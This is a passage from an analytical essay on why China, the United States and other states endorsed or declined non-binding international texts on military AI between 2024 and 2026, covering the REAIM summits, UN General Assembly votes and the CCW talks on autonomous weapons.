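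The spokesperson, Mao Ning, did not mention it either. According to the transcript, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024), she said that China had sent a delegation at the organisers' invitation and that the delegation had explained China's principles for governing AI. She listed five:

1. A prudent and responsible attitude.
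2. Developing AI for good.
3. A people-centred approach.
4. Agile governance.
5. Multilateralism.

Mao said that other participants had recognised these principles well and that China would remain "open and constructive". She also cited the Global Initiative for AI Governance, which Xi had launched in October 2023, and called for agreement through dialogue on how to standardise the military use of AI. She neither acknowledged nor explained China's decision not to endorse the Blueprint.

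Her principles do not obviously conflict with the text. Endorsers of the Blueprint want AI to be "ethical and human-centric", which is close to a people-centred approach, and their call for flexible governance that keeps pace with technology resembles agile governance. Multilateralism is harder to match because REAIM is a summit series outside the UN, though the Blueprint refers to work in the CCW and other UN bodies. At the Hague summit in 2023, China also recommended working through the UN, but it still endorsed the Call to Action.

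Outside commentators soon suggested a reason, which Mao had not given. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) says China opted out "likely for strategic reasons" and cites observers who suspected that it wanted to keep up with the United States in military AI. The article also reports that China's representatives stressed their country's own global initiative at the ministerial meeting. That emphasis is on record, but the strategic motive is an inference that Mao's answer neither confirms nor rules out.

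## Refusals and "no" votes in 2025 and 2026

China gave no public reason for declining the Blueprint. The United States endorsed it but began refusing other non-binding AI texts within five months, and publicly explained some of those refusals.

### Paris, February 2025

France and India chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Its non-binding closing statement dealt with civilian AI and called for open, inclusive, ethical and safe AI, less harm to the environment, and closer international cooperation. About 60 countries and organisations endorsed it, including France, India and China, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

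The closest thing to an official American reason is Vance's speech to the summit, which argued against excessive regulation. Britain's stated objection was almost the opposite, that the text did too little. The prime minister's spokesman said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with the harder questions of national security. He denied that Britain was following the United States, and pointed out that it had signed other agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity. Three days later the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which is consistent with the complaint about security.

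### The General Assembly votes on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two REAIM summits, also sponsor a yearly General Assembly resolution on military AI. The United States voted for the first in 2024. In 2025 it voted against the second, which became resolution 80/58.

The text had changed little in between. According to a United Nations transcript, a Dutch diplomat told the First Committee, which handles disarmament, that the main new element was three days of informal exchanges in Geneva and that the sponsors did not presume any fixed endpoint. The rest of the resolution urges states to address the opportunities and dangers of military AI nationally, regionally and globally.

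The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* names the opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained.

The committee voted separately on 14 of the resolution's paragraphs before voting on the whole text. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) shows that three of these paragraphs drew no votes against and none drew more than four, so no paragraph was opposed by all five states that rejected the resolution. Those states seem to have objected to the project, or to where it might lead, more than to any particular passage.

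In its *Explanation of vote*, the United States told the committee that the Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It warned that the resolution could be the start of a global regime with centralised control over a critical technology and over American soldiers. It also said that trying to settle the future of AI at the UN would grossly violate national sovereignty and "stifle innovation".

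This is the clearest official use of the competitiveness argument against a non-binding text. The delegation objected that the talks might lead to a later regime that would harm innovation. It did not say that three days of talks in Geneva would themselves slow any American company or military programme, and it named no paragraph that would. David Sacks had a similar fear about voluntary testing in the United States. The fear is harder to justify here, because an American president can make a voluntary review mandatory, while the General Assembly cannot impose rules on the United States.

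Innovation was only one of several objections, and the delegation spent more words on sovereignty and control. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, nevertheless connects the vote to Trump's call to win a race for global dominance in AI and to technology executives' claims that even mild international controls threaten their work. This is plausible because the same administration was making the race argument at home.

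Some of the resistance was unrelated to AI. In the same statement, the delegation objected to references to gender and to the UN's development goals in a report on cybersecurity, though it let the related resolution pass by consensus. It also explained its vote against a resolution on environmental norms in arms control agreements. The full Assembly adopted that resolution by 178 votes to 1.

The American position changed when Trump replaced Biden. The Biden administration had endorsed the Blueprint and supported the first resolution while restricting chip exports to China, so it evidently did not think that competing with China required it to refuse these texts. In September 2025, several weeks before the committee vote, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally.

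The delegation did leave one option open. It said that the United States welcomed engagement with other nations on military AI outside the UN.

### The resolution on nuclear command

On the same day, the Assembly adopted a second new resolution, 80/23, on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Mexico was among the countries that proposed the resolution.

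*Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a UN General Assembly resolution, "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines that affirm this and explain how they apply it. They should also tell "relevant forums" what steps they have taken, voluntarily and without prejudice to national security. The preamble lists the dangers, including hallucinations, hacking and less time to decide. Despite the word "demands", the resolution is non-binding, like the other one.

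Six of the world's nine nuclear-armed states voted against it: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted against it. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, did not. The UN's meeting summary does not name the 44 abstainers, so it alone does not show whether China voted yes.

Britain, France and the United States, three of the nine states that voted no, had already made promises on human control very close to what the Assembly was demanding, so the nine votes should not be read as support for automated nuclear war. The resolution takes note of a statement by Britain and France that they maintain human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons, and the United States had joined them in almost the same promise in 2022. The resolution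 also notes the narrower promise that Biden and Xi made in Lima. For the three Western governments, it would mainly have added a request to publish how they put human control into practice, and a text that ties the question to abolishing nuclear weapons.

The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will called the opposition and abstentions of nuclear-armed states and their allies a signal of "grave danger" in its *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. Japan, which relies on American nuclear weapons for protection, abstained in committee. It said it had considered the balance between the opportunities and risks of AI, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*.

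### A Coruña, February 2026

At the third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, the United States had a chance to show what it meant by engagement outside the UN.

The summit's outcome text, REAIM's Pathways to Action, is more practical than the Blueprint. Among other things, it calls for:

- updated risk assessments before an army deploys an AI system;
- tests built into procurement, with certification where appropriate, and a defined set of uses for which each system has passed them;
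- audit trails and a way to report incidents;
- a named official in each government, such as a chief responsible AI officer;
- voluntary exchanges of information, possible visits to facilities, and arrangements for communication in a crisis.

The wording of the Pathways makes the refusals harder to explain by what the text required. The Pathways are more detailed than the Blueprint but contain no commitments, while the Blueprint contained three modest ones. Endorsers "invite all stakeholders", including states, companies and universities, to take the listed steps "as applicable", and many of the steps begin with words such as "consider" or "encourage".

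The Pathways omit the Blueprint's clause on nuclear weapons, and China still declined to endorse them. However, the stated purpose of the Pathways is to put the principles of the Hague text and the Seoul Blueprint into practice, and endorsers are to make those principles known to their arms industries. A government that had refused the Blueprint would therefore have supported it indirectly by endorsing the Pathways.

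The passage on human control is about as flexible as the Blueprint's. Decision-support software should not replace human judgement, but the degree of human involvement depends on the context, the task, the system, and how tired its operators are. One unusual passage warns that artificial general intelligence or superintelligence could outpace the methods armies use to check their systems.

Only 35 of the 85 countries present had endorsed the text when the summit closed, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. That is 41%, compared with about 64% in Seoul. The undated list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) has 45 names, still well short of the Blueprint's 63. Britain, France and Pakistan are the only nuclear-armed states on it. The United States, China, Russia, India and Israel are missing, as are some smaller countries that had endorsed the Blueprint,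 such as Brunei.

Reuters quoted no explanation from Washington or Beijing, but it reported two general reasons for reluctance at the meeting. Several delegates and other participants said tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina of the UN's disarmament research institute, who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

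The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, who supported the text, described the problem as a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible restrictions but do not want to limit themselves when their adversaries may not. This is the military form of the race argument. It applies well to a binding limit on weapons but less well to the Pathways, because a state that endorsed them and then tested its weapons exactly as before would give up nothing that an adversary could exploit.

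### The UN panel and the New Delhi declaration

A week later, on 12 February, the General Assembly approved the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by 117 votes to 2. The 40-member panel will assess AI's effects and risks but has no power to regulate. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and China, Russia and most American allies voted in favour, as AP (2026) reported.

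Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the United States, called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence". She said her country led the world in AI and would do all it could to speed up innovation, but she put more weight on who might influence the panel. She said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might sway, and she criticised how the UN had picked the panel's members. The Secretary-General had chosen the 40 members, including two Americans and two Chinese, from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies. Supporting a panel of scientists does not cede any authority to it, so her objection to ceding authority was also about what the UN might do next.

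A state's vote does not always reflect its view of the proposal itself. Ukraine, for example, abstained because it objected to one member of the panel, a Russian expert on AI regulation, and not to the panel's purpose.

Nine days after that vote, the United States endorsed a non-binding declaration on AI. The declaration came out of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the successor to the Paris summit, and covered access to AI, economic growth and voluntary cooperation. India announced on 21 February that 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed it, including the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. Kratsios, who led the American delegation, had repeated in his speech there that his government rejected global governance of AI, and he evidently saw no conflict between that position and the declaration.

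The Trump administration is willing to accept some multilateral texts on AI. In the same month that it declined one on military AI and voted against a UN panel, it accepted a civilian declaration that promoted adoption and growth and created no new authority.

### The positions side by side

The table covers the main texts from September 2024 to February 2026. For the two December 2025 resolutions on military AI and autonomous weapons, the UN named every country that voted no or abstained. The table counts all other countries as voting yes, although in each vote 16 of the UN's 193 members did not take part. "Not opposed" means that a country did not vote against the text but may have abstained or been absent.

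| Text | United States | China | Russia | India | United Kingdom | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Blueprint for Action**, Sept 2024 | Endorsed | Declined | Not invited | Declined | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| **Paris statement**, Feb 2025 | Declined | Endorsed | Not on list | Endorsed | Declined | Endorsed |
| **Resolution 80/58**, military AI, Dec 2025 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
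| **Resolution 80/23**, AI in NC3, Dec 2025 | No | Not opposed | No | Not opposed | No | No |
| **Resolution on autonomous weapons**, Dec 2025 | No | Abstained | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Pathways to Action**, Feb 2026 | Declined | Declined | Not on list | Not on list | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| **UN scientific panel**, Feb 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Not opposed | Yes | Yes |
| **New Delhi declaration**, Feb 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |

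China declined the two REAIM texts but did not vote against any of the four UN texts, even though resolution 80/58 addresses many of the same issues as the Blueprint and was led by the same two countries. Under Trump, the United States has refused texts inside and outside the UN. Russia voted against all three military resolutions and for the civilian panel. France supported every text except the resolution on nuclear command.

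### Geneva and New York, June to November 2026

The exchanges that the United States had voted against took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. They were the first meeting on military AI under UN auspices, and the United States did not attend (Klare, 2026). It therefore had no diplomat there to argue against the regime its delegation had warned about.

In the autumn the First Committee again voted on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports 163 votes in favour, and Legal AF's *U.N. Faces PRESSURE to REIGN IN AI Before It's TOO LATE* (2026) reports five against. Support had grown slightly and opposition was unchanged since the previous year, when the committee approved a similar text by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions.

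The American "no" votes that autumn went well beyond AI. On 29 October the committee approved a resolution on the illegal trade in small arms by 178 votes to 1, with only the United States against, according to 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026). From 2022 to 2025 the committee had adopted the same resolution without a vote. The United States is not in a race with China over small arms, so a general change in how Washington treats UN disarmament texts must account for at least part of its record on AI.

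In late November, Russia's own draft on AI governance went to the Second Committee, which handles economic questions. The draft affirms that the UN has a role in bringing countries together on non-military AI. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), though Kommersant counted 42 abstentions. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

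This time many of the governments that usually support UN texts on AI objected. The European Union complained that the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had properly discussed it. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said their objections were mainly procedural. The United States argued that the draft favoured particular technologies. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, said the text's supporters wanted a digital future not dictated by a few countries and corporations. Russia has opposed UN talks on military AI while asking the UN to do more on civilian AI, and several European governments have done roughly the reverse.

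### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The last decision of the year was potentially the most serious, because it concerned a treaty. Since 2023, a group of experts under the CCW had worked on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a good enough basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 states held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

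The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the United States was expected to oppose this. Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding treaty and about a dozen against, including the United States, Russia and Israel. Heute's *Diese vier Staaten blockieren Killerroboter-Verbot* (2026) also listed India as an opponent.

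Russia blocked the conference's opening session on the first morning over the European Union's right to speak, and the conference never formally adopted its agenda or rules of procedure. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, told Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that delegates spent the whole week in informal talks.

The most detailed account of those talks is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and some of his information comes from delegates in the corridors. By his account, the text weakened in roughly this order:

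1. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. A clear majority supported it early in the week.
2. By Thursday evening, delegates had bracketed all its main terms as disputed. Alternatives included "consider and formulate" for "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" for "protocol".
3. On Friday afternoon the text became a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law. Few delegates seemed to know what the term meant.
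4. During the night it became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
5. At about two on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
6. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia reportedly insisted on the last two changes, and its chief delegate is said to have had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Løvold also blames the United States for weakening the text, both during the week and at the expert group's September session, but the specific objections he describes from the final night are Russian. Under the consensus rule one objection is enough, so the United States did not have to reveal whether it would have blocked the stronger version alone.

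Conference members agreed to spend 2027 and 2028 on the task. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty. Campaigners called it a watered-down mandate.

The word "elaborate" probably matters less than they feared. At Russia's request, the General Assembly set up a committee in 2019 to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later it had a treaty. But that mandate specified a convention, whereas the CCW's new mandate specifies only "an instrument", which could be another non-binding text, and any member can block even that. Still, the new mandate is for the experts to produce the instrument itself, when previously their task was to formulate elements of one.

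Rauf expects that if there is little progress in the next two years, the states that most want a treaty will consider negotiating one outside the CCW, as supporters of the ban on cluster munitions did. Russia and the United States could not block such a treaty, but neither would have to obey it.

China's position lies between the two camps. It has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, and in a 2022 paper to the CCW it proposed prohibiting those it called unacceptable. It described these as weapons that are lethal, act without human control throughout a mission, cannot be stopped once they start, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Weapons that remain under human control and that an operator can halt at any time would stay legal.

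If the ban covers only weapons with all five features, almost no army would want the weapons it prohibits, and adding a stop button would be enough to make a weapon acceptable. China could therefore support such a treaty without giving up any weapon it is likely to build. In December 2025 it abstained on the General Assembly resolution that called for completing the CCW experts' work with a view to future negotiations, while the United States and Russia voted against it. The accounts of the final night in Geneva do not list China among the states that resisted the word "negotiate".

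## Why decline a commitment that does not bind?

China supports a treaty ban on weapons that almost no army would want, yet it declined to endorse the non-binding Blueprint. Whether a text is legally binding is evidently a poor indicator of how much a government would give up by endorsing it.

### What a non-binding text can cost

Lawyers call texts like the Blueprint soft law. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal judge how hard a law is by whether it is binding, how precise it is, and whether an outside body can interpret and enforce it. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) adopts this definition and summarises the theory behind it. States tend to choose soft law when a binding rule would limit their freedom in a sensitive area (a "sovereignty cost"). Soft law is also easier to negotiate, and easier to revise when nobody knows how a technology will develop. This explains why the REAIM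 hosts chose a declaration over a treaty.

Abbott and Snidal note that states sometimes design soft law "as a way station to harder legalization". A government that does not want a binding treaty may therefore prefer to refuse the non-binding declaration that could lead to one.

Non-binding commitments sometimes lead to binding law. *Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) cites two declarations on the Baltic Sea, from 1988 and 1992, which prepared the way for a binding convention on its marine environment. It adds that non-binding texts can guide the interpretation of treaties and influence customary law, the rules that bind states because most states follow them and accept them as law. For example, the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians but does not specify how to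 test targeting software. If dozens of governments have endorsed testing and audit trails, a lawyer can argue that an army that skipped both broke the existing rule. A state that never endorsed them could at least reply that it had not accepted that standard.

Any government that expected the REAIM process to expand was right. South Korea's Foreign Ministry described the Blueprint as "a roadmap for establishing norms", and General Assembly resolutions and talks in Geneva followed, though these are still far from a treaty.

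Breaking a non-binding promise can also damage a state's reputation. Guzman and Meyer (2010) argue in *International Soft Law* that this happens because such promises create expectations about the state's conduct. One of their examples of soft law is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. The Soviet Union wanted the Act because it recognised Europe's post-war borders, and accepted its human rights passages in return. Within a year, dissidents in Moscow had founded a group to monitor those promises, and Western governments raised Soviet violations at follow-up meetings for years.

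Critics could use a text on military AI in the same way. Suppose an army has endorsed the Pathways, which call for audit trails, and one of its drones kills civilians. A legislator could ask to see the audit trail. The government must then either reveal something about a secret system or refuse, which may look like an admission that no audit trail exists. Such requests matter more to a government with a free press and an independent legislature, so they should worry the United States more than China.

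All these costs are modest, but so are the benefits of signing a modest text. A simple condition for endorsing it is

B + R > q × C,

where B is the goodwill a government gains by endorsing, R is the criticism it would face for refusing, q is the chance that it will later want to act against the text, and C is the embarrassment if it does. If B and R are each worth 1 and C is worth 15, a government should endorse when q is 10%, because 2 is more than 1.5. It should refuse when q is 20%, because 2 is less than 3.

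A more detailed text raises q because more actions would conflict with it. R falls when other important states also refuse. In 2024, headlines such as GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* singled out China, but in 2026 China and the United States shared the criticism.

### China's stated principles

Li Chijiang, deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, led China's delegation to A Coruña. He restated the five principles that Mao Ning had listed after Seoul and explained some of them. According to the ministry's summary, published in English in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, Li said that weapon systems must always remain under human control and that countries should "abandon the obsession with absolute military advantage". He explained that agile governance means sorting AI systems into tiers and managing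 each tier differently. He also said that the UN should play its due role, and that China would keep bringing AI into its armed forces but would not join an arms race. The summary gives no reason for declining the Pathways.

China's State Council Information Office argues in its November 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, that exclusive codes of conduct drawn up by blocs of countries "cannot replace universally accepted international norms" and must not become an excuse for sanctions. The passage covers outer space, cyberspace and AI, and does not mention REAIM.

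In the white paper, China also argues that each state should decide for itself what to disclose about its nuclear weapons, and that openness about intentions and policies matters most at present. It describes its promise never to use nuclear weapons first as "the most practical measure of transparency". On this view, a government shows restraint by declaring a policy and need not describe its command systems. China is improving those systems, including early warning and rapid response, where AI could be useful.

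### One journalist's account of both refusals

Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, offered a fuller explanation after A Coruña. The newspaper belongs to Beijing's Communist Party committee, so Jin's article may reflect official thinking, but it is one informed reading and not a statement of policy.

According to Geopolitechs's summary of Jin's account, the United States mainly fears that international rules would erode its lead by slowing its technology and limiting how it deploys weapons. It also prefers to write rules with its allies rather than with China, and it wants to stay ambiguous about autonomous weapons. Jin writes that China doubts vague phrases such as "responsible use" and sees no mechanism to offset the advantages of countries that developed military AI early. China also suspects that the framework would entrench Western dominance. Because it is catching up quickly, it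 wants room to develop and deploy its own systems.

Jin adds that both countries regard the declaration as incomplete and of little value because neither can check whether the other is keeping its word, and because the technology changes faster than diplomats can write rules.

Jin writes of an American refusal to accept binding rules, but the Pathways bind nobody. He also presents the text as both too vague to be worth signing and a threat to China's freedom of action. Both could be true if Beijing expects Western governments to define "responsible" later and then judge China by their definition. Jin describes American motives from a rival's perspective, and he attributes to strategy what may partly be the Trump administration's general dislike of multilateral texts.

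### Six explanations against the record

Jin's account combines several explanations that make different predictions:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fear of losing the race** | States decline texts that might slow their forces and accept texts that promote growth | The US warning that UN talks would stifle innovation; its endorsement in New Delhi | Biden endorsed the Blueprint; China voted for resolution 80/58 |
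| **Objection to the forum or the drafters** | China prefers UN texts, and the United States prefers texts written with allies | China voted for 80/58 and declined two REAIM texts | China endorsed the Hague Call; the United States declined the Pathways |
| **Secrecy and unverifiable promises** | States decline texts that call for disclosure or depend on a rival's honesty | No nuclear-armed state voted for 80/23 | REAIM disclosure is voluntary; Xi made an unverified promise in Lima |
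| **Nuclear ambiguity** | Nuclear-armed states decline texts with a nuclear clause and accept those without one | China's choices in 2023 and 2024 | China and the United States declined the Pathways, which have no such clause |
| **A text too vague to sign** | More detailed texts win more support | Britain's objection in Paris | The more detailed Pathways won fewer endorsers than the Blueprint |
| **Alliance politics** | Support falls when allies quarrel | Fewer states endorsed in 2026 | China declined in 2024, before the quarrel |

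China endorsed the Hague Call but not the document from the Seoul summit in September 2024. This reversal is the most useful test of why states decline, because the same two countries led both summits. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Fox News (2024) that China is always wary of agreements it did not help to design and sees them as attempts to limit its military edge. But China had endorsed the Hague Call, and it joined the Arms Trade Treaty in 2020 without having led the negotiations, so something else must have changed before the Seoul summit.

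The nuclear clause was one new element of the Blueprint. Xi's promise in Lima two months later suggests that China did not object to human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China may have objected to the Blueprint's wider wording, which also covers early warning. It may also have preferred to make such a promise directly to an American president rather than alongside 60 other governments.

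By the Seoul summit, China also had a rival text to promote, its Global Initiative for AI Governance. It may also have objected to the Blueprint's call for controls on "irresponsible actors", which it could have read as support for American chip controls. In its white paper, China objects to countries that restrict technology exports in the name of non-proliferation. No Chinese official has publicly given any of these reasons.

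The A Coruña summit came close to testing whether the nuclear clause explains the refusals, because the text REAIM published there does not contain the word "nuclear". RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) finds the omission unsurprising, since nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. But China still declined, and so did the United States, which had accepted the clause in Seoul. Nuclear ambiguity can therefore explain at most China's refusal in 2024, though it might have had some influence in 2026 as well, because endorsers of the Pathways agree to build on the Seoul Blueprint.

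The votes on resolution 80/23, about AI in nuclear command, give more support to nuclear ambiguity as a reason for declining. Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) lists the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan among the endorsers of the Blueprint, but none of them voted for the resolution. A January 2026 RSIS commentary gives their reasons. The three Western states said the resolution left out AI's possible benefits for nuclear command. Pakistan, which abstained, said it covered too few of the risks and did not account for how differently states manage and disclose their systems. Russia, which voted no, wanted nuclear-armed states to discuss the subject among themselves first.

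The benefits are more than an excuse, since better analysis of satellite data could reduce false alarms. But *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, concludes that the major nuclear powers voted no to avoid future commitments that might constrain them. The simplest reading is that these governments would accept a statement of principle but not a request to publish how they apply it. Secrecy explains that difference well but is a weak explanation for the REAIM refusals, because endorsers of the Pathways share information only "where consistent with national security", and each government decides what that means.

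Jin's other point about secrecy, that a rival could cheat, has a similar weakness. If nobody can detect cheating, a cynical government loses nothing by signing. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on that basis. A rival's cheating is a bigger problem for governments that expect to keep their word, or whose critics will make them keep it. This again suggests that Washington, which signed in 2024, should have been the more reluctant of the two.

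### A quarrel over whose rules

Shaffer and Pollack think that scholars of international law rely too much on the prisoner's dilemma. In that game states agree on what cooperation would look like and worry only about cheating. Real governments often disagree about whose version of the rules should prevail. Game theorists model this with a game called the Battle of the Sexes, after a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. Applied to AI rules, with the American payoff first, it looks like this:

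| | China backs the American text | China backs its own text |
|---|---|---|
| **United States backs its own text** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **United States backs the Chinese text** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Once the United States and China back the same text, neither gains by abandoning it, so verification would not help. The difficulty is agreeing on a text, because each would rather hold out for its own version. Shaffer and Pollack expect states in this position to look for the forum where their views are most likely to win and to promote rival texts there. By the end of 2023, the United States had its Political Declaration and China had its Global Initiative.

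A preference for the UN fits China's record better than the AI race does. China declined the Blueprint, then voted for the similar resolution 80/58 at the UN, where it has more support. RSIS rejects the idea that the UN talks drew states away from REAIM, since the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored both. But even if a sponsor sees the two processes as complementary, another government may use one as a reason to skip the other. China does not always favor UN texts, however. It abstained on resolution 80/23, which Reaching Critical Will says Mexico introduced. It also endorsed the Paris and New Delhi declarations, which came from outside the UN but dealt with civilian AI. China seems to care most about the forum when the subject is military and American allies are in charge.

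The same explanation fails for the United States, which declined the Pathways three months after its diplomats welcomed engagement on military AI outside the UN. The game also assumes that both countries prefer a shared text to none, which is doubtful for the Trump administration.

### Vague texts and nervous allies

Vagueness is probably not the main obstacle to support. China endorsed the Hague Call, which required little of it, and the Pathways, the most practical of the three REAIM texts, have the fewest endorsers. Yasmin Afina also reports that some governments were uneasy about more concrete policies. Signing a useless text commits a government to little, so a government that calls a declaration too vague usually needs a further reason to decline it.

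Alliance politics better explains the low turnout in 2026. Horowitz and Kahn argue in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that governments unsure of their standing with the United States find it hard to sign principles that the great powers may oppose. They also report that the United States and China sent much smaller delegations to Spain than to Seoul. RSIS adds that the dispute over a possible American annexation of Greenland had strained relations in the weeks before the summit.

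Most allies signed anyway. The list from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs includes 24 of NATO's 32 members, among them Denmark, which governs Greenland's foreign and defence policy, as well as Japan, South Korea and Australia. Poland and the three Baltic states are not on it. They depend heavily on American protection, so their absence fits the alliance explanation. But they also border Russia and had recently decided to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because of the Russian threat, so they may have been wary of any new restraint. Or they may have had no objection and just not signed yet.

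### How much the race explains

Other causes mostly explain China's refusal in 2024 better than the AI race does. The Blueprint would not have slowed Chinese forces, and China was already competing with the United States when it endorsed the Hague Call. The Blueprint's nuclear clause and China's objection to Western-led rules both fit the timing more closely. Still, competition is a plausible additional motive, given Jin's remark that China needs room to catch up.

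The AI race has more to do with American refusals since 2025, because American diplomats have cited innovation and their country's lead. But the current government would probably have refused even without the race, since Biden endorsed the Blueprint and the Trump administration voted against even the small arms resolution.

Competition may have influenced the drafting of these declarations more than states' decisions about signing them. Drafters who want the support of major military powers avoid deadlines, thresholds and prohibitions. The Blueprint's assurance that responsible AI need not hamper innovation seems aimed at governments worried about falling behind. If so, the race helps explain why the texts are so weak, even where it does not explain which states declined to sign.

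### Whether endorsement changes conduct

A state can comply with a declaration that has no effect on its conduct. Shaffer and Pollack draw on the legal scholar Kal Raustiala's distinction between compliance, where conduct matches a rule, and effectiveness, where the rule caused the conduct. The United States could comply with its own Political Declaration from the first day because the draft restated Pentagon policy. Countries that already test their weapons carefully are the most likely to endorse a text on testing, so simply comparing endorsers with other states would exaggerate the text's effect.

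Governments sometimes follow commitments that do not bind them. The United States never ratified SALT II, a 1979 treaty that limited Soviet and American nuclear missiles and bombers, but President Reagan said his country would keep to it as long as the Soviet Union did. Guzman and Meyer note that both sides kept to it for several years. But each side could count many of the other's weapons by satellite and compare them with the treaty's numerical limits. The REAIM texts set no such limits, and a foreign government cannot see whether an army keeps audit trails.

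The more likely effects are within governments. An official who wants money for testing can cite a minister's endorsement, and a small defence ministry can use the Pathways as a checklist. RSIS (2025) doubted that the Blueprint would achieve much unless states committed resources to it. Horowitz and Kahn are more hopeful about cooperation because armies themselves want to learn how to use AI safely. Commanders have no use for weapons that fail unpredictably, so much of the advice in these texts would be worth following even without an agreement.

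### Declarations without the great powers

Horowitz and Kahn think middle powers should carry on without the United States and China. Middle powers started REAIM and could use it to help other armies write policies and share lessons, which would continue some of the work previously done under the American declaration. In Horowitz and Kahn's view, the organisers should always invite the great powers but not worry about how far they take part. They also think it would be a mistake to scale back the summits until Washington's intentions are clearer.

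The 45 endorsers also buy weapons. If they all put the Pathways' testing and documentation requirements into their contracts, manufacturers would have a commercial reason to meet them, even in countries that refused to sign. The effect would be weaker for states that depend on American equipment and cannot easily demand changes to it. More than 160 states joined the mine ban, and the legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped even though the United States, Russia and China did not join.

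But the withdrawal of Poland, Finland and the Baltic states from the same treaty shows how such restraint can fail, because a country with a stronger neighbour outside the agreement carries most of the risk. ORF similarly argues that India, which has fought recent clashes with two nuclear-armed neighbours, cannot risk "doctrinal rigidity" on military AI. Ruben Brekelmans drew a different conclusion from the same pressure, telling Reuters that the speed at which Russia and China are moving makes it more urgent both to develop military AI and to work on its responsible use.

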